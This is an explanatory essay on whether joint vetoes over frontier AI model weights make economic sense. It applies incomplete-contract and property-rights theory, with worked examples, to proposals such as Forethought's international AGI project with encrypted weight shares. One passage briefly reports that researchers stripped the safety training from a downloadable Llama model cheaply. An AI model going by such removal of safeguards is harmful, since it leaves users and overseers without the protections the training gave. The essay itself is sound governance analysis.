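# Joint vetoes over frontier AI model weights: when the economic case against joint ownership applies

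## What is a joint veto over model weights?

A joint veto over model weights is an arrangement in which two or more parties must all agree before anyone may take a specified action with a trained AI model, such as publishing or running it. Writers on AI governance have suggested such arrangements for frontier models, the most capable models of their day, mostly to stop one company or government from taking sole control of a very powerful system. Economists have a separate literature on shared control, which developed around factories, mines and firms. Much of it since the 1980s has dealt with who should control an asset so that the people who depend on it have good reason to invest.

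### Weights, copies and release

Today's AI models consist mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. A developer produces the weights by training the model, which means running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the numbers little by little to improve its output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, describes the weights as the parameters that define how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

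Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), on which more than 100 experts advised. Copying a finished model's weights costs about as much as storing and sending a large file. Once one party shares information with another, the recipient controls it too, and usually no technical barrier stops the recipient from passing it on. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) call this general difficulty the "copy problem" in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*.

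This is why release, meaning making the weights available outside the group that holds them, is permanent. While a developer hosts a model on its own computers, it can monitor use, cut off abusers, repair faults and withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses all these powers over a copy someone else has downloaded. The new holder can also remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama model, a downloadable model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Websites that host models can take a file down, which hinders casual users, but anyone who saved the file can upload it elsewhere. Theft would have much the same effect as release, without anyone's agreement. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of stolen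 weights as of December 2025.

A custodian is a party that holds the weights, a part of them, or a key that others need in order to use them.

### Copying, releasing and running

A veto can cover any of three acts, which differ in how often the custodians have to decide and whether they can undo a mistake.

Copying means making another usable set of the weights inside the group, say for a second data centre. A party with a full copy and its own computers no longer needs anyone's consent to run the model or release it, so vetoes over running and release achieve little without some control over copying. Consent to release, unlike a refusal, can never be reversed. The group runs the model every day to serve customers, support research and earn back the cost of training. A custodian with a veto over running may be able to withdraw its consent at any time, so its partners depend on its goodwill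 for as long as they use the model. The economic objection to shared vetoes is therefore probably stronger against a veto over running than against a veto over release alone.

Existing technical proposals control different acts, such as releasing a model or running it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which special chips encrypt the weights during training. The developer can keep training and testing the model, but nobody can deploy it outside authorised machines until an oversight body issues a key. In more elaborate versions, several parties would have to issue the key jointly. Model locking controls copying and release, but it does not stop the developer from running the model on its own premises for harmful ends, which is a large gap if the developer is the party of concern. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 scheme to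 control running, in which chips would execute instructions only after several parties had signed them cryptographically. It compares the scheme to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person to concur.

### Custodians who build and custodians who guard

Custodians also differ in what they have put into the model. In one case that Bluemke and colleagues consider, several actors pool data, computers or researchers to create a model and want a say in how the group later makes money from it. In another, a company that built a model alone gives an outside party a share in governing it, so that the outsider can see how and when the company uses the model and confirm that it obeys some rule.

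*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is a recent plan for custodians that build the model themselves. It proposes that states with considerable AI talent and computing power that cannot match the United States or China on their own train frontier models together. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. They leave the founding members to decide whether to license the finished model, run it centrally for all members or release it, so the plan does not yet establish a joint veto.

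Most key holders in model locking guard the model rather than invest in it. They might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators, and they need not have contributed any chips or engineers. This matters because the economic argument is about incentives to invest. A party that only guards the model has little investment of its own to protect, but its consent can still be worth a great deal to those who did invest.

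### The Forethought proposal

The most fully specified proposal of this kind is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note of January 2026 by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means here an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, and do them more cheaply. MacAskill's model for the project is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats as proof that governments can build a commercial technology together. (Intelsat's definitive agreements took effect in 1973, and its privatisation followed in 2001.)

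Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries could join later, and so could companies, though without votes. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the development, and members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside it. The founders would pay in proportion to their equity, so they would be builders in the financial sense even if few of their officials work on the model. The cost is very uncertain. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Abecassis and colleagues use a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, which gives roughly $38 billion for 2030.

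If it proves technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Decrypting them would require agreement from two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Strictly speaking, this is a threshold rule, which requires a set number of custodians, fewer than all, to agree. No founder could block decryption alone, but any four together could. The newsletter edition of the note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, names Shamir's Secret Sharing as one possible method. This cryptographic technique splits a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them restores it and any smaller number reveals nothing.

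Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. All would have kill switches that the leadership of every founding country could access. MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept this. A milder variant, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, would give each founding country a share of the chips and the means to destroy that share if it thought the others were breaking the agreement.

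Voting is separate from decryption. Votes follow equity: 52% for the United States, 15% for the other eight founders together, 10% for countries in good standing with the project, and 23% for later buyers. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has alone. Major decisions include releasing the weights, deploying a model, and setting the basic aims and limits that developers train into it. These need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the note's appendix requires only the two thirds of the votes. That is probably an oversight in a quick draft, but it matters a lot to a country like New Zealand. Its consent to a release would count as one of nine under the main text, but only as a small part of the 15% under the treaty.

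MacAskill's purpose in all this is to keep any single country from ending up in control of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and so to lower the risk of a world dictatorship. The specific case he has in mind is that the United States takes full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. A voting rule would be little help at that point, since a government prepared to seize the buildings would also be prepared to ignore the vote. Encrypted weights might help, because the United States would hold one share and need five more. (They would help less if the model were already running, and so already decrypted, when the seizure came.)

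No government has adopted this plan, and MacAskill does not present it as finished. The note is work in progress from a line of research he does not intend to pursue, and he calls it "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". Since first writing it, he has become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all, partly because he now gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems safe. The note is useful as an example because it specifies who the custodians are, which acts they control and how many of them must agree, so one can examine how each provision would affect a founder's willingness to invest.

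### What happens where the agreement is silent

The veto matters largely because no real treaty specifies what each founder may do with the model in every situation that might arise. Real contracts are vague and leave out important things, so economists call them incomplete contracts. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on this subject, made this point central to his prize lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017). For example, the nine founders might agree on who may use the model for medical research and discover two years later that it can design chips, a use the treaty doesn't cover.

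When a contract doesn't specify how an asset may be used, the holder of the residual control right decides. Hart equates ownership with this right. In the chip-design case, it would belong to whichever founders can grant or withhold decryption.

Hart illustrates why this matters with a power plant that builds next to a coal mine. Their long-term contract covers the quantity, quality and price of the coal but leaves out ash content, which later turns out to be important. The mine may be within its rights to deliver coal with a lot of ash, and it can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal because bringing coal from elsewhere would cost the plant a great deal. This is called hold-up, which means using a partner's dependence, after the partner has invested, to take part of the gain from that investment. Similarly, suppose the Netherlands spends $40 million adapting the shared model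 to design chip-making machines, expects to gain $100 million from using it, and then needs five other founders to agree to decryption. If they ask for $70 million in total, the Dutch government does better to pay than to walk away, since the $40 million is already spent. It would still end up $10 million worse off than if it had never started.

How much the other founders can demand depends on the Dutch outside option, meaning what the Dutch could get without an agreement. If the same work on a freely downloadable model would bring in $80 million, the others could charge at most $20 million for their consent. The outside option may be fairly good, since the *International AI Safety Report* put the best downloadable models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

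The payment only transfers money from one founder to another, and in Hart and his co-authors' formal models the parties always reach a sensible bargain in the end. The damage occurs earlier, when a party foresees the bargain and invests less. The power plant, for example, may choose a site halfway between several mines, even though this makes its coal more expensive to transport. Hart gives a similar example of a mine manager whose mine the power plant has bought. She now needs the owner's permission to act on an idea for running the mine better, and the owner can claim part of the gain in return, so she has less reason to come up with ideas. A joint veto puts every custodian who invests in the model in that manager's position towards the others.

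In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Oliver Hart and John Moore reduce ownership to the power to exclude others from an asset, which is very close to what the holder of a decryption key has. Their formal result is that no more than one party should hold a veto over any asset if the parties are to invest as much as possible. MacAskill's proposal deliberately spreads the power to exclude across nine governments so that no single government holds it alone.

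## Why does the theory say only one party should hold a veto?

Hart and Moore reach their result with a model that has two dates. Before the first date, the parties sign an incomplete contract, which settles who will control which assets but not how much anyone must invest or what work they will do for each other later. At the first date, each party decides how much to invest, for instance by learning a skill that is useful only with a particular machine. At the second date, the parties bargain over how to use the machine and share the gains.

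By the time the parties bargain, each can see how much the others have invested, but a judge can't, so no party can sue another for learning too little. Hart and Moore also rule out early agreements to share costs or profits, because a party could hide its profits as perks or later refuse to cooperate until it got better terms than it had signed.

### The chef, the skipper and the tycoon

The paper opens with the example of a chef on a luxury yacht. The chef can spend 100 learning a particular cuisine, and the resulting dinners would be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on board. No other customer wants them, and no other yacht cruises nearby, so the skill has no value elsewhere. The yacht's skipper is easy to replace. If the chef learns the cuisine, the chef, skipper and tycoon together gain 140.

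Whether the chef trains depends on who owns the yacht. If the skipper owns it, the trained chef needs the skipper's permission to use the galley and the tycoon's agreement to buy the dinners. If the three split the 240 equally, the chef gets 80, which doesn't cover the 100 spent on training. The chef expects this and doesn't train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with the tycoon, gets half of the 240, and gains 20 after the cost of training. The chef would also get 120 by owning the yacht.

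A joint veto has the same effect as ownership by the skipper. If the chef and the skipper each had to consent before anyone used the yacht, the chef would again expect 80 and decide not to train. The skipper would then earn nothing from the veto, since there would be no dinners to share. The skipper might promise the chef a larger share beforehand, but could break that promise once the chef had spent the money.

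Hart and Moore then let the skipper invest too. The skipper can spend 100 to learn the history of the local islands, which adds another 240 to the value of the trip. If the chef owns the yacht, only the chef invests, and if the skipper owns it, only the skipper does. If the tycoon owns it, both invest, because each of them needs the tycoon's agreement anyway and no longer needs the other's. The best owner in this example is therefore the tycoon, who invests nothing but whom the other two can't do without.

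Another version is closer to the split decryption key in MacAskill's proposal. The chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, and neither part is useful without the other. Other customers can now hire the yacht, and the tycoon can invest too. Each of the three investments adds 240. The chef and the skipper each need the other's consent, so each can expect 120 from investing. The tycoon needs consent from both and can expect only 80. If the chef owned the whole yacht, the chef could expect 240 and the tycoon 120, while the skipper would still expect 120. The chef and the tycoon would therefore have more reason to invest, and the skipper would have as much as before.

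### Sharing the gains

An equal split seems natural when every party is equally necessary, but Hart and Moore need a rule that also covers cases where some parties could earn part of the gain without the others. They use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953.

A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to what a group can earn with the assets its members control, taken over every order in which the parties could join. When the skipper owns the yacht, the group can earn nothing until all three have joined, so the last to join adds the full 240. Each party is last in two of the six possible orders, which gives an average of 80. When the tycoon owns the yacht, the group can earn 240 once both the chef and the tycoon have joined. Each of them is the later of the two in half of the orders and gets 120 on average, and the skipper gets nothing.

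In symbols, let v(S) be what a group S can earn with the assets it controls. Party i's Shapley value is the sum, over every group S that includes i, of

p(S) × [v(S) − v(S without i)], where p(S) = (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!

for a group of s parties out of n. With three parties, the weights p(S) are 1/3 for the full group, 1/6 for each pair and 1/3 for a party on its own. The smaller groups never actually form, since everyone cooperates in the end. They matter because they determine how much each party could threaten to do without the others.

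### Why everyone invests too little

The same weights determine a party's marginal share, the part it keeps of each extra dollar of value that its own investment creates. Hart and Moore assume that people invest in human capital, meaning skills that stay with the person who learned them, so an investment adds value only to groups that include the investor. They also assume that the return from investing a little more never falls when the investor has more partners and assets to work with. That return is therefore highest in the full group with all the assets, where it equals the return to everyone together. The investor receives an average that includes the returns in smaller groups with fewer assets, so its own return can't exceed the return to everyone together.

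This leads to Proposition 1. However the parties divide control, none of them invests more than the ideal amount, and they generally invest less. If a change in control raises some parties' marginal returns and lowers nobody's, investment and total surplus will rise or stay the same. This further assumes that one party's investment doesn't make another's less worthwhile. Single ownership, where one party alone decides who may use the asset, isn't ideal either, so the proposition is only a way to compare imperfect arrangements.

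In Proposition 3, Hart and Moore show that however the parties are divided into two camps, one camp or the other should control each asset. If neither camp controls an asset, giving it to one of them lets its members do more without the other side, so their returns on investment rise or stay the same. The members of the other camp lose nothing, because they couldn't use the asset on their own before either. By Proposition 1, total surplus can't fall and will usually rise.

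Proposition 4, that no more than one party should have a veto over an asset, follows from Proposition 3. Suppose Japan and Germany can each block the use of a model. A camp that includes Japan but not Germany can't use the model because Germany can refuse, and the opposing camp can't use it because Japan can refuse. Neither camp controls the model, which contradicts Proposition 3, and the second veto has weakened someone's incentive without strengthening anyone else's.

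MacAskill's rule requires six of the nine founders to decrypt the weights, so no single founder has a veto and Proposition 4 doesn't apply. The rule still conflicts with Proposition 3, because if the founders split five to four, neither side can decrypt the weights. A simple majority rule would always leave one side in control.

"Should" is meant fairly weakly in these propositions. Hart and Moore explain in a footnote that at least one of the best arrangements has the stated property, though others may do equally well. So a second veto never helps in their model, but it may do no harm. For example, if every party is indispensable to every asset, it makes no difference who controls what, because nobody could accomplish anything alone, even with full control.

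### Two custodians and one model

A two-party example shows how large the loss can be. *Two Remarks on the Property-Rights Literature* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) restates the theory with a buyer, a seller and one asset. The example uses that set-up, with a set of model weights as the asset. The figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars.

Custodian A sells a service that uses the model, and custodian B runs the model on its computers. A can invest x in learning to make the service more valuable. B can invest y in learning to run the model more cheaply. The service is worth v = 300 + 20√x to A, and B's cost of running it is c = 300 − 20√y. Without investment the service breaks even, so the whole gain comes from what the custodians have learned. An investment of e by either custodian adds 20√e to the gain.

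Ideally, each custodian would keep investing until the next dollar created one dollar of value. The slope of 20√e is 10/√e, which equals 1 when e is 100. Each investment would then create 200 at a cost of 100, so the two together would produce a surplus of 200.

Under a joint veto, neither custodian can use the weights without the other, so both get nothing if they fail to agree. They split the gain equally. After paying for its own investment, A has

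(v − c)/2 − x = 10√x + 10√y − x.

A receives only 50 cents of each extra dollar it creates, so its share of the value from investing x is 10√x. The slope of that share is 5/√x, which equals 1 when x is 25, so A stops there. B faces the same calculation and also invests 25. The service is worth 400 and costs 200 to run, so each custodian receives 100 and keeps 75 after subtracting its investment. The total surplus is 150.

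Now let A alone control the weights. If A and B fail to agree, A can hire another operator, which has learned nothing about this model and charges 300. A would then earn v − 300, and B, without the weights, would earn nothing. Working with B instead saves 300 − c, and the two split that saving. The formulas in Maskin and Tirole then give

A: v − (c + 300)/2 − x = 20√x + 10√y − x

B: (300 − c)/2 − y = 10√y − y.

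A now keeps all of each extra dollar it creates and invests 100. B still keeps half and invests 25. The service is worth 500 and costs 200 to run. A pays B 250 for running it, which leaves A with 150 and B with 25 after their investments. The total surplus is 175.

| Arrangement | A invests | B invests | A ends with | B ends with | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint veto | 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
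| A alone controls the weights | 100 | 25 | 150 | 25 | 175 |
| Ideal investment | 100 | 100 | depends on the split | depends on the split | 200 |

More generally, a custodian with marginal share m invests 100m² and adds 200m − 100m² to the total. The addition is 75 with a share of one half and 100 with a full share. Since the two custodians are symmetric, sole control by B would also give a total of 175. If one custodian's investment were more productive, that custodian should have control.

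B invests the same amount in both arrangements but ends up 50 poorer when A has control. B would therefore want at least 50 in advance for giving up its veto, and A, which gains 75, could afford to pay it. Hart and Moore assume that parties strike such deals at the start and that everyone has the money to do so. Companies might make such a deal, but a government that wanted its veto as protection against another country's dictatorship would probably not sell it for a share of the commercial gain.

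### Why the outside option matters

The extra 25 in the example comes entirely from A's ability to take the weights to another operator. Moore's *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986* gives the general rule for two parties who split the surplus equally. Half of a party's incentive to invest comes from what the investment adds to their joint gain, and half from what it adds to that party's outside option. A joint veto removes the outside-option half for both parties, because neither can use the asset elsewhere.

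In the example, A's skill is worth as much with another operator as with B, so A's marginal share rises from one half to one. This is the most favourable case for single ownership. If the skill were only half as useful with another operator, A's share would be three quarters, A would invest about 56, and the total surplus would be about 169. If nobody except B could run the model at any sensible price, A would gain no bargaining power from controlling the weights, and the total would fall back to 150. Maskin and Tirole also note that without a workable outside option, no other simple assignment of ownership improves on joint ownership. A joint veto therefore reduces the surplus most when one custodian could do well with the model without the other, and little or not at all when the custodians need each other.

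(They also show that an option to sell one's share can do better than either arrangement in the table, so these aren't the only possible contracts.)

### What the result depends on

*Joint Ventures and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm* (Gattai and Natale, 2014) reviews 24 papers that find a case for joint control, generally by dropping one of the standard assumptions. The conclusion that only one party should hold a veto evidently depends on those assumptions, and some of them look doubtful for frontier AI.

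One condition is that the parties can't specify the investment in a contract. Hart points out that if they can, they can agree on it and pay compensation in advance, and hold-up no longer distorts it. Part of what MacAskill's founders would contribute is money, and a treaty can specify the amount and the date. A treaty can't so easily specify whether a country will send its best engineers, or how hard its chip companies will work on adapting their designs. The argument against a joint veto applies much more to contributions like these than to the money.

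Another is that people invest in their own skills. Hart and Moore acknowledge that Proposition 4 may fail when they invest in the asset itself, which is called embodied investment and describes much of what goes into training a model. AI may also change how much knowledge stays with people in the first place. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, apply the same theory to a headquarters and two local managers. As long as the managers' local knowledge can't leave their heads, the group does best when they own the equipment that goes with it. Once AI can record that knowledge and pass it on, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue, the balance shifts towards ownership by headquarters. (*Delegation Rights* (2026) uses the theory for a different AI question, a user's right to let an AI agent act inside an existing online account.)

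The assumption that more partners and assets always raise the return to investment is not obviously true. If it fails, parties may invest too much, and Hart and Moore say that hold-up can then be useful because it discourages the excess. A similar problem arises when parties choose which skills to learn. A company that might one day run the model with only some of its partners has a reason to learn skills that suit the smaller group, even if other skills would be worth more to the whole project. A joint veto held by all the partners removes that reason, since no smaller group could use the model. This seems to be an advantage of the veto that the two-party example leaves out, because each custodian in it has only one thing to learn.

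Economists disagree about how much the theory depends on the Shapley value. Hart and Moore think it depends rather little, at least when each party only decides whether to invest. Their argument then needs only the premise that a party's share of a fixed gain shrinks as more people have to agree. Moore later sounded less confident, citing 1998 work by David de Meza and Ben Lockwood in which an outside option matters only if it is better than what the party would get by staying. Under that rule, the theory's predictions about ownership can change radically. This is a problem for the theory because nobody knows which bargaining rule best describes nine governments bargaining over a decryption key.

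### Good incentives and good decisions

The theory ranks arrangements by how strongly they encourage investment beforehand. It gives almost no guidance on which arrangement leads to wiser decisions afterwards, because Hart and Moore assume that bargaining is costless, that all the parties have the same information, and that they always make the decision that is best for them as a group. Suppose that releasing the weights would earn A 30 and cost B 50. Under a joint veto, B refuses. Under A's sole control, B pays A something between 30 and 50 not to release them. The weights stay private either way, and only the payment differs. Hart and Moore note that it wouldn't matter who had control if nobody had any investment to make.

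This leaves out the situation MacAskill wants a joint veto for, because a government determined to seize the project might refuse any payment to hold back. A model in which the parties always reach the best bargain can't show whether nine key holders would be better than one at stopping such a government.

Both economists have since called this a weakness. Hart calls it a significant limitation that the model can explain bad later decisions only where a party lacks the money to pay for a better outcome. Moore writes that hold-up is important but that, in the world at large, "ex post inefficiencies are even more important". He means losses that occur after the investments, when the parties fail to do what would benefit them all.

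The 1990 paper does suggest a rough way to include such failures: suppose that any agreement between two parties has a small chance of falling through, even when both would gain from it. Needing fewer agreements is then better, which is another argument against shared vetoes. If each agreement independently had a 5% chance of failing, a founder that needed the consent of all eight others would succeed about 66% of the time, compared with 95% for a founder that needed only one owner's consent.

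Those failures to agree are simply a loss when the custodians want to run the model for a good purpose, but they protect the custodians when the proposal is to release the weights and doing so would be a mistake. In the two-custodian example, single ownership is worth 25 more than a joint veto. The custodians would therefore be better off with the veto if it reduced their own expected losses from bad decisions by more than 25, even without counting harm to outsiders.

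## Are model weights the kind of asset the theory assumes?

In the two-custodian example, single ownership produces a surplus of 175 and a joint veto produces 150. That comparison treats the weights rather like the yacht, which exists before anyone invests in it and can belong to only one side. But weights are the product of investment, and anyone who has them can copy them. The comparison also assumes that an owner could use the weights profitably with someone else, which depends a lot on who has the chips.

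### Investment that stays in the weights

Proposition 4 may fail for embodied investment, which includes much of the work of training a model. When a custodian pays for a month of computing, supplies medical data or lends engineers to rescue a failing training run, it improves the weights. That improvement remains if the custodian later leaves, although its engineers take some know-how with them.

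In a footnote, Hart and Moore imagine two people who build something together and plan to sell it when it is ready. Whoever owns it at that point receives the proceeds. If one of them owns it alone, the other has no reason to help build it, so it may be better for them to own it jointly and split the money. Unlike the chef, who could always threaten not to cook, a builder who has finished has nothing left to withhold. A company whose data has already shaped the weights is in much the same position.

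Hart developed this case in his 1995 book *Firms, Contracts and Financial Structure*. As Gattai and Natale report it, two managers depend on an asset that the first one owns. The second manager's work is embodied in the asset, so it improves what the owner could do alone and strengthens the owner's bargaining position. Expecting this, the second manager invests less. Under a joint veto, the first manager can't use the asset alone, so the second manager's work no longer strengthens the first's bargaining position. The second manager then invests more and the first invests less, and the veto is better if the gain outweighs the loss. Gattai and Natale add that the same reasoning covers intangible assets such as a brand, so it shouldn't matter that weights aren't a physical object.

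### How much has to stay

*Incomplete Contracts, Shared Ownership, and Investment Incentives* (Schmitz 2017) uses λ for the portion of an investment that stays in the asset when the investor leaves. If we add λ to the two-custodian example, A still controls the weights and B still runs the model, but a portion λ of the savings B creates now stays in the weights.

If A and B fall out, A hires another operator. That operator used to charge 300 and now charges 300 − λ20√y, because part of B's work is still there. A can therefore earn 20√x + λ20√y without B, compared with the 20√x + 20√y that they can earn together. B's cooperation adds only the difference, (1 − λ)20√y, and the two split it equally. After paying for its investment, B has

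(1 − λ)10√y − y.

B's marginal share is therefore (1 − λ)/2. If nothing stays in the weights, B keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar it creates, as before. If everything stays, B keeps nothing and doesn't invest. A keeps its full dollar in either case, because it can use its own work with or without B.

A custodian with marginal share m adds 200m − 100m² to the surplus. The total under A's ownership is therefore

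100 + 100(1 − λ) − 25(1 − λ)².

The total under a joint veto is 150 whatever the value of λ, because neither custodian can use the weights alone, however much of the other's work they contain. The two totals are equal when

(1 − λ)² − 4(1 − λ) + 2 = 0,

which gives 1 − λ = 2 − √2, so λ = √2 − 1, or about 41%.

| Portion of B's work that stays in the weights | B's marginal share | B invests | Total if A owns the weights | Total under a joint veto |
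|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 25 | 175 | 150 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 16 | 164 | 150 |
| 41% | 0.29 | 9 | 150 | 150 |
| 70% | 0.15 | 2 | 128 | 150 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 150 |

The 41% comes from Schmitz's formula for the non-owner's investment, but he does not report the figure himself. His model has a different cost curve but gives the same threshold when the two parties are equally productive. If A is much more productive than B, discouraging B matters less. Even when all of B's work stays in the weights, A should own them alone if A's ideal investment would create more than three times as much surplus as B's.

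The threshold also depends on the bargaining rule. De Meza and Lockwood (2003), in *Appropriability, Investment Incentives and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm*, use their 1998 rule, under which an outside option matters only if it is worth more than staying in the deal. In their version of the yacht example, the chef owns the yacht and the skipper can invest in a better cruise. Studying charts would cost the skipper 11 and raise the cruise's revenue from 80 to 100. The chef could earn 50 without the skipper either way, so the skipper would gain the whole 20 and would invest. If the investment also includes altering the keel, its total cost rises to 16. The altered keel stays with the yacht and raises what the chef could earn without the skipper to 60, so the skipper would gain only 10 and wouldn't invest.

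Under that rule, A would receive what it could earn alone in the two-custodian example, and B would receive the rest. B's marginal share would be 1 − λ instead of (1 − λ)/2, and the joint veto would be better only if more than about 71% of B's work stayed in the weights. Embodied investment therefore favours a joint veto under both rules, but the amount needed is quite uncertain.

λ is also hard to estimate for a real custodian. It should be close to 1 for a custodian that supplied only data and computing time, and close to 0 for a health ministry that has taught its doctors to use the finished model. If the ministry had instead trained its medical knowledge into the shared weights, λ would be closer to 1, even though the work had the same purpose.

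### Choosing a better owner

The 41% threshold applies to the custodian that doesn't own the weights, and the custodians can choose who owns them. Suppose a laboratory trains the model, so its whole contribution stays in the weights, while a government invests only in teaching its staff to use the model. If the government owns the weights, the laboratory invests nothing and the total is 100. If the laboratory owns them, it keeps all of each dollar of value it adds, the government keeps half of each dollar it adds, and the total is 175, which is better than under the veto. Schmitz proves more generally that if two parties have equal costs, and one invests in the asset while the other invests in skills, the one that invests in the asset should own it.

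In the example, a joint veto therefore beats both forms of single ownership only if more than 41% of each custodian's contribution stays in the weights. A group of states that train a model together might meet this condition, but a company that builds a model and a government that only uses it probably wouldn't.

Some embodied contributions are also easy to replace. Rosenkranz and Schmitz, in *Joint Ownership and Incomplete Contracts*, find that if the parties' investments are perfect substitutes, joint ownership can't be the best arrangement in a one-time relationship, even when the investments are in physical capital. Suppose the gain in the two-custodian example depends only on the total invested and equals 20√(x + y). A sole owner would invest 100 by itself and produce a surplus of 100, the maximum. Under a joint veto, each custodian would keep half of any extra gain, so together they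 would invest only 25, for a surplus of 75.

Computing time stays in the weights more completely than any other contribution, but it gives the least support to a joint veto because one party's computing time is close to a perfect substitute for another's. A training run benefits about equally from Canadian and German chips of the same type. A single party may be unable to afford a run that costs $1 trillion, but that is a reason to pool money, and doesn't by itself justify giving every contributor a veto. The argument from embodied investment is strongest for contributions that nobody else could easily make and that a contract can't specify, such as the effort a country's best engineers put into a training run.

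### Separate assets and deliberate dependence

Hart's case for joint ownership involves one asset, or several that are useless apart. Gattai and Natale explain that the case fails if each party works on a different asset and can own the one it works on. Neither owner can then use the work its partner has put into the other asset, so neither gains bargaining power from that work. A joint veto offers the same protection, but separate owners can also take their assets to other partners. In the two-custodian example, separate ownership would produce from 150, if neither asset had any outside use, to 200, if each was worth as much elsewhere.

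Some parts of an AI project are separable in this way. A custodian can keep its data centre and its original data set, and it can sometimes store an adaptation of the model as an add-on file. The trained weights can't be separated, because nobody can identify which numbers came from Japan's data and hand them back. Splitting a decryption key among the custodians doesn't create separate assets either, since one share is useless alone.

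*Investments in physical capital, relationship-specificity, and the property rights approach* (Schmitz, 2013) raises a different objection. In its model, all investment is embodied, but the owner can realise only part of its value without the partner. If that part is small, the partner's work does little to strengthen the owner's bargaining position, so the partner has less to fear from single ownership. For example, if B is 70% as productive as A, a joint veto beats ownership by A only when A could realise more than 68.5% of the value alone.

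Schmitz then lets the parties choose this percentage. In the same example, they would make A the owner and set it at about 34%. This gives A less reason to invest than before and B more, and the total is about 4% higher than under a joint veto. The gain shrinks as the parties become more alike. If they are equally productive, Schmitz's formulas imply that the asset should be worth nothing to A without B, and single ownership then produces exactly what a joint veto does.

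For model weights, this might mean designing the model to run well only on B's chips, or leaving B in charge of a component the model needs. That would give B something close to a technical veto, but A could still run the model badly. Gattai and Natale doubt that the choice would be easy in practice. If the parties can't write a contract about their investments, they may not be able to agree on how specific those investments should be either.

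Schmitz's 2017 paper contains a more general objection. Under a joint veto, a failure to agree leaves everyone with nothing. Schmitz shows that if the custodians instead hold ownership shares that still count when they fail to agree, suitably chosen shares always do at least as well as the veto. In the two-custodian example, equal shares give each custodian a marginal share of (3 − λ)/4 if λ is the same for both. The total is 187.5 when nothing stays in the weights, 175 at the 41% threshold, and 150, the same as under the veto, when everything stays. Schmitz concludes that embodied investment isn't a convincing explanation for joint vetoes and that explaining them requires something else, such as private information.

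However, it isn't clear what half of a set of weights would mean after a break-up. Schmitz notes that in his model a half share is equivalent to a 50% chance of getting the whole asset. Governments worried about dictatorship would hardly accept a coin toss over the weights of a superintelligent model, even if two companies might accept one over a patent.

### When both sides can have a copy

In Hart and Moore's model, at most one of two opposing camps can control an asset, as is true of a yacht. But both camps can hold a complete copy of a model's weights and use it at the same time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that copying is cheap, but their formal model gives each asset a single owner.

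Analysing this case requires separating the right to use an asset from the right to stop others from using it. Bel (2006), in *Access, Veto and Ownership in the Theory of the Firm*, and Mai, Smirnov and Wait (2011), in *Ownership, access and sequential investment*, both make this distinction. In Mai, Smirnov and Wait's model, a group controls an asset if it has access to it and nobody outside the group can veto its use. According to Mai and colleagues, Bel's main result is that if having one asset always makes investment in the others more worthwhile, everyone should have access to every asset and nobody should have a veto.

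In the two-custodian example, suppose both custodians invest only in skills, each has a full copy of the weights, and each can find an equally good partner elsewhere. Neither needs the other's consent any longer, so each keeps every dollar it creates. Both invest 100, and the total is 200, the ideal that neither single ownership nor a joint veto could reach. This is probably too optimistic for two companies selling the same service, because competition would lower their prices. Their customers would benefit, but the companies would have less reason to invest.

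So the failure of the exclusion assumption doesn't support the joint veto. If anything, it makes the economic argument against it stricter, since the best number of vetoes falls from at most one to none. But it also shows how little that argument has to do with safety, because if nine governments each had a copy, any one of them could release the model or run it for any purpose.

Copying is a problem for single ownership too. A partner that helped to train the model may have had access to the weights, and if it kept a copy, the supposed sole owner can't deny it access. Custodians who want either single ownership or a joint veto have to use technical means to create the exclusion that a yacht provides naturally. MacAskill's encrypted shares are an attempt to do this.

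Mai and colleagues describe an exception to universal access, in projects where some parties invest first and then share the costs of those who follow. With full access, the followers may invest so much, partly at the first investors' expense, that the first investors therefore lose interest in starting. It can then be better to let the first investors veto the use of some assets, and possibly to give more than one party a veto. AI projects often follow this order, since someone has to train the base model before others can adapt it. Whether the exception applies would depend on how much of the cost of adaptation fell on those who paid for the training.

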